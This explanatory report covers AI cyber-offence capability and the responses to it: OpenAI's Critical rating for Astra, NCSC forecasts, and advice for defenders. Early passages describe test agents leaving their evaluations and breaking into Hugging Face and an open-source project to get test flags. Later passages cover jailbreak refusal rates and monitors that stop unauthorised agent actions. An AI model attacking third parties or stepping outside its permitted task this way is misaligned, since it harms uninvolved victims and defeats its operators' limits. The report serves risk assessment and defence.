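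None of this explains why models behave differently under similar conditions. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had internet access and disabled filters in AISI's runs, but one went outside the test far more often, so the models' own dispositions very probably played a part. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, and METR estimates that this model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Developers have good reason to keep training for persistence because it helps agents finish long tasks, but it also keeps them searching after the permitted routes have run out.

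### Counting risk without an attacker

SaferAI's estimate of expected damage starts with the number of attackers, so it is zero if nobody is hostile. Accounting for these incidents requires a second calculation that starts with the number of runs by people who mean no harm. As a hypothetical example, if companies and laboratories make 10,000 long runs a year, agents attack an outsider in 0.1% of them, and 5% of those attacks succeed, there will be an average of one break-in every two years.

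This risk also calls for watching a developer's own researchers, who have the strongest models, large budgets and fewer safeguards, whereas a criminal may have only a cheap or stolen model. Checking customers' identities or closing suspicious accounts does nothing about an agent that a developer launches itself.

The victims are also harder to predict. Criminals choose companies with money or valuable data. The agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold information about a test, and AISI's agent chose an open-source project because it seemed to offer a way to get a flag. An agent could likewise target the freight company's web host because it might help with the agent's task, even if the host has nothing worth stealing.

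For now, this risk is probably smaller than the risk of deliberate misuse. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and demanding a ransom wouldn't help an agent capture a flag. However, such incidents are easy to mistake for ordinary crime. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were the likely intruders. A company with less monitoring than OpenAI might never have found out.

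## How developers and security agencies judge the risk

OpenAI decides how closely to guard a new model by comparing the model's abilities with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The framework has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical, and autonomy is a factor in both.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in an operation. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, is also rated High.

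### The two Critical clauses

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough.

To meet the zero-day clause, a model must find zero-day flaws and turn them into working exploits "without human intervention". It must do this for flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The clause excludes human help during the work but doesn't specify how detailed the initial instructions can be. If a researcher told the model which browser to attack and what kind of flaw to look for, it would still qualify if it did the rest alone.

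The attack clause requires a model to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". At the freight company, "get the customer database" would count as such a goal, but a plan that named the old server and the stored password would be too specific, even if the model then carried it out without human help.

A model can meet one clause without meeting the other. One model might be excellent at finding browser flaws but fail to navigate a company network. Another might take over networks in original ways, using stolen passwords and badly configured servers, without needing a zero-day.

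Both clauses leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement. They don't quantify "many", "hardened" or "novel", and they don't set a success rate. A model that produces an exploit once in 200 attempts might or might not count, though an attacker with a large budget could use such a model. The clauses also leave out how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, so a Critical rating is not an estimate of risk.

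### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first model to reach Critical.

Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. In the process, it found and exploited two zero-days.

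Experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, because a model can't recall a flaw that nobody has published. The rest of the zero-day clause has weaker support. A few browser components and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how much the experts helped. OpenAI also describes Critical there as a model working "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker requirement than "without human intervention", because a model could meet it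 even if an attacker approved three decisions in an afternoon.

The Irregular tests described earlier give less support to the rating, because Astra solved no challenge in the hardest category and the browser it attacked was running without its sandbox. The two sets of tests used different targets, and their results may also differ because of how much time and expert attention the model got.

The attack clause describes an attack on a whole network, and none of OpenAI's published examples is one. AISI's Zero Energy result, published three months later, is better evidence for this clause. Both Astra models got an objective and no hints, and they did original research to reach it, which fits "novel". "Hardened" fits less well because the router was misconfigured and some Windows protections were missing. The goal wasn't very high-level either, because it specified what to recover: one administrator's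 password hash. An agent told to steal the company's research would have to work out which account it needed.

The rating is probably right, even though none of these tests fully satisfies either clause. If OpenAI had waited for a test that did, it would have had to release Astra under weaker rules or delay it for months. Constantin reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its November launch.

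### What the rating changed

OpenAI released Astra but initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend access to them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

Everybody else gets a model that should refuse forbidden cyber requests. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to screen for abuse and places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying may lose access.

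Another monitor checks for actions the user didn't authorise. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For software that calls the model directly, the task ends. These controls make the public product less autonomous without making the model less capable. They also hinder honest users, and OpenAI warns that long-running agents may trigger them by mistake.

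### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't require autonomy, although an autonomous agent could provide that much uplift.

A model that made expert attackers ten times faster but needed constant direction could therefore cross DeepMind's threshold and stay below OpenAI's Critical level. An agent that could break into anything by itself but cost too much for almost anyone to run might reach the Critical level without crossing DeepMind's threshold. DeepMind's definition is closer to what matters, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would do with it. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about those estimates.

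The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 had no formal threshold for cyber capability, but Anthropic committed to keep assessing it and to consider releasing capable models in stages. It began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*, Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of large software companies, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

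Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help. An earlier attempt with Opus 4.6, on an older version, had found 22. Because the versions differed, not all of the increase is due to the model, but early access clearly helped Mozilla. Deciding case by case whether to release a model lets a developer respond to abilities that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would make the company hold a model back.

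### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC judges the threat to British organisations rather than the abilities of one model. Its formal assessments express likelihood in a fixed set of terms that British intelligence analysts share. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, "likely" means 55 to 75%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, was more specific about automation. In autumn 2026, its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the period to 2028. The agency's November 2026 annual review includes a chapter on the subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*. On 1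 December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

| Date | Judgement | Stated confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attackers will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Classified intelligence, industry, academic and open sources |
| 2026 lecture | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | NCSC assessment |
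| November 2026 | AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | Annual review |
| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Annual review |
| 1 December 2026 | The newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own | "Possible – perhaps likely" | Zero Energy, and the security practices the NCSC commonly sees |
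| 1 December 2026 | Open-weight models will have comparable abilities during 2027 | Likely | AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag |

In the May 2025 assessment, the NCSC concluded that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It expected them to automate parts of an attack, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or changing malware to avoid detection. It also thought only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. The assessment cites no test or incident, so outsiders can't check how the NCSC arrived at its judgement of "unlikely".

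Zero Energy doesn't prove that forecast wrong. "Unlikely" allows for about a one-in-three chance, the period hasn't ended, and AISI's test was only a simulation. In the documented real attacks, people still chose the targets or set up the tools. But the statement that skilled attackers would have to remain in the loop now looks doubtful, because the Astra models got through a difficult part of an intrusion without human guidance. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

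Other parts of the assessment have proved more accurate. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods instead of creating new ones, and most attacks with ARTEX and similar tools fit that description. The agency also said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Google has since found an agent that writes exploits from software updates.

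By early 2026, official warnings had begun to include test results. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes a letter that ministers sent to businesses on 15 April. The letter cited AISI's tests of Mythos and a doubling of AI cyber capabilities roughly every four months. AISI's own estimate in February had been 4.7 months, and rounding it down to four raises the implied growth from about sixfold a year to eightfold.

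The judgements about 2028 concern different events from the May 2025 judgement. In a lecture covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected attackers to use AI on known flaws in old technology. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports the annual review's forecast about ransomware. A gang whose members direct every step could fulfil either prediction, as long as AI found the flaws or helped run the malware. The change from "unlikely" to "highly likely" therefore does not show that the NCSC considers fully autonomous attacks much more likely than before.

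According to Computer Weekly, Horne also disclosed that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on critical infrastructure over the past year. Those attackers already have skilled people, so autonomy would mainly let them attack more targets at once.

The December post comes closest to revising the old judgement. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that Haigh was thinking particularly of networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The 2025 forecast was about advanced attacks, and breaking into a badly maintained network may not require one. Haigh's wording in the blog post, "possible – perhaps likely", also isn't a term on the formal scale. Even so, the agency had expected skilled people to remain involved, and it now thinks a model might compromise some British companies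 without them.

### What the agencies want defenders to do

The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The freight company might have decided in 2025 to accept the risk from its forgotten server because only a skilled intruder would bother to examine it. That reason no longer holds, even though the server hasn't changed.

Haigh's top priority is reducing what attackers can reach. An organisation should disconnect anything that doesn't need to face the internet, and put much of the rest behind a login system or a private network. It should know who owns each remaining system, whether they maintain it quickly enough, and whether they could detect an intrusion, isolate the system and recover. Help Net Security reports that the advice for a system that can't be scanned, patched or monitored is to replace it or take it offline, and until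 then to assume that someone may already have compromised it.

Removing a system from the internet protects it from outside attack however fast the attacker's model works. Patching depends on speed, because attackers can learn from each update where the flaw was. If an agent needs 12 hours to write an exploit, a company that installs the update after five days is exposed to that exploit for four and a half days, while one that installs it within eight hours is not exposed to it. Few small companies could patch by hand within hours, as the NCSC advises, so in practice they would need automatic updates or fewer systems that require urgent patches.

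Speed matters after a break-in too. Suppose an agent sets off an alarm at the freight company as it starts its attack at 6 p.m. on Friday. It would finish before midnight at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, or at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday at the median pace. If the security staff first look at the alarm on Monday, they will be too late to stop the attack. Even a company with somebody on duty can lose hours if that person has to find a director to approve shutting down a server.

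Haigh advises monitoring continuously, planning how to isolate systems and rehearsing the response. A company can settle many decisions in advance, for example by letting the person on duty disconnect any machine that isn't essential. For larger-scale defence, the NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield". According to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, it would use some AI agents to look for weaknesses and others to stop attacks in real time.

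Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea and argues that security teams working at human speed will struggle against attacks at machine speed. But he warns that in hospitals and industrial plants, the wrong defensive action can do as much damage as an attack. The AI defender that locked itself out in *Synthetic APTs* is a reason to take his warning seriously. Automatic responses are easiest to justify where a mistake is easy to undo, such as suspending one account for an hour.

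The rest of the list is familiar: passkeys (or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't possible), protected administrator accounts and tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying only the urgency is new.

### When open-weight models might catch up

The NCSC expects open-weight models to have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Help Net Security quotes the agency's reasoning, which is that Astra already exists and AISI's work suggests open-weight models trail the strongest ones by four to six months.

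OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put a comparable open-weight model between January and March 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, which would put its counterpart between mid-March and mid-May. The NCSC's estimate of "during 2027" is therefore more cautious than it needs to be, given its own figures. Lyptus Research estimates the lag at 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range.

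The weak point is the assumption that a past lag applies to a new ability. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model catches up with the older model, so nobody has yet measured one for the Astra models' results on the Zero Energy range. Some abilities may also take longer to match than the average lag suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out roughly two months apart, yet only Astra could solve Zero Energy. An open-weight model that matched Sol on schedule, between November 2026 and January 2027, might still make no progress on that range.

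Even a constant lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to six months behind has a horizon between 41% and 55% as long as the leader's. The lag could also grow if open-weight developers improve more slowly than the leaders or withhold models they consider too dangerous.

Other considerations make the forecast more worrying for defenders. No developer can cut an attacker off from a model he has downloaded, so the open-weight release may be his first real chance to use such an ability, even though the ability is months old by then. He could also put the model in a better scaffold and run it as often as his hardware allowed.

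The forecast is a reasonable basis for planning because the recommended work takes months and is worth doing anyway, but it is less certain as a prediction, especially about the first half of 2027. The clearest test would be to run new open-weight models on Zero Energy after AISI has fixed the router. If none of them gets through by the end of 2027, the lag for this kind of ability was longer than the NCSC assumed.

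### A new threat, or old weaknesses found faster

Horne launched the annual review with a warning about "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". But he insisted that AI has not created new ways to attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He blames vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, which attackers can now find and exploit at much greater scale and speed.

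The review's figures support him. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote access service. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases. It classed 80 of those as nationally significant.

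Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that the most under-appreciated threat is AI exposing organisations' existing vulnerabilities faster than they can respond. He expects companies that can't use AI for defence to suffer, but thinks the country will end up better protected.

At the same event, AISI's chief information security officer, Ben Dewar-Powell, emphasised the automation of the whole attack. He expects campaigns that once took weeks to take hours and run in parallel, which would "completely change the economics". The ministers wrote in their letter that attacks no longer depend on a small pool of highly skilled criminals. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand says it also expects AI models to change the threat considerably, and describes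 Mythos Preview as able to complete a series of tasks by itself.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as new. Horne and Whitehouse are talking about the weaknesses, and Dewar-Powell is talking about the work of exploiting them. Both views would be right at the freight company, where the forgotten server is an old weakness but an agent that examines it for a few dollars is new.

Developers and security agencies differ in substance if fixing the familiar weaknesses would no longer be enough. Closing the four ways in that attackers now use would prevent 88% of incidents at large organisations if attackers never tried another, but an attacker who can look for another route will not simply give up. The 88% also doesn't show how many incidents involved a flaw the victim could have fixed, because the four categories don't separate old flaws from zero-days.

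Zero Energy is the best evidence that the familiar fixes might not be enough, but because the Astra models started inside the network, the result is mainly a reason not to rely on internal controls alone. Haigh calls it a step change and still recommends those fixes, which is consistent with his view that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. For a company with a forgotten server, the old weaknesses are still the urgent problem. The result matters more to organisations that have fixed them and had assumed that an intruder who got in would need rare skill to go further.
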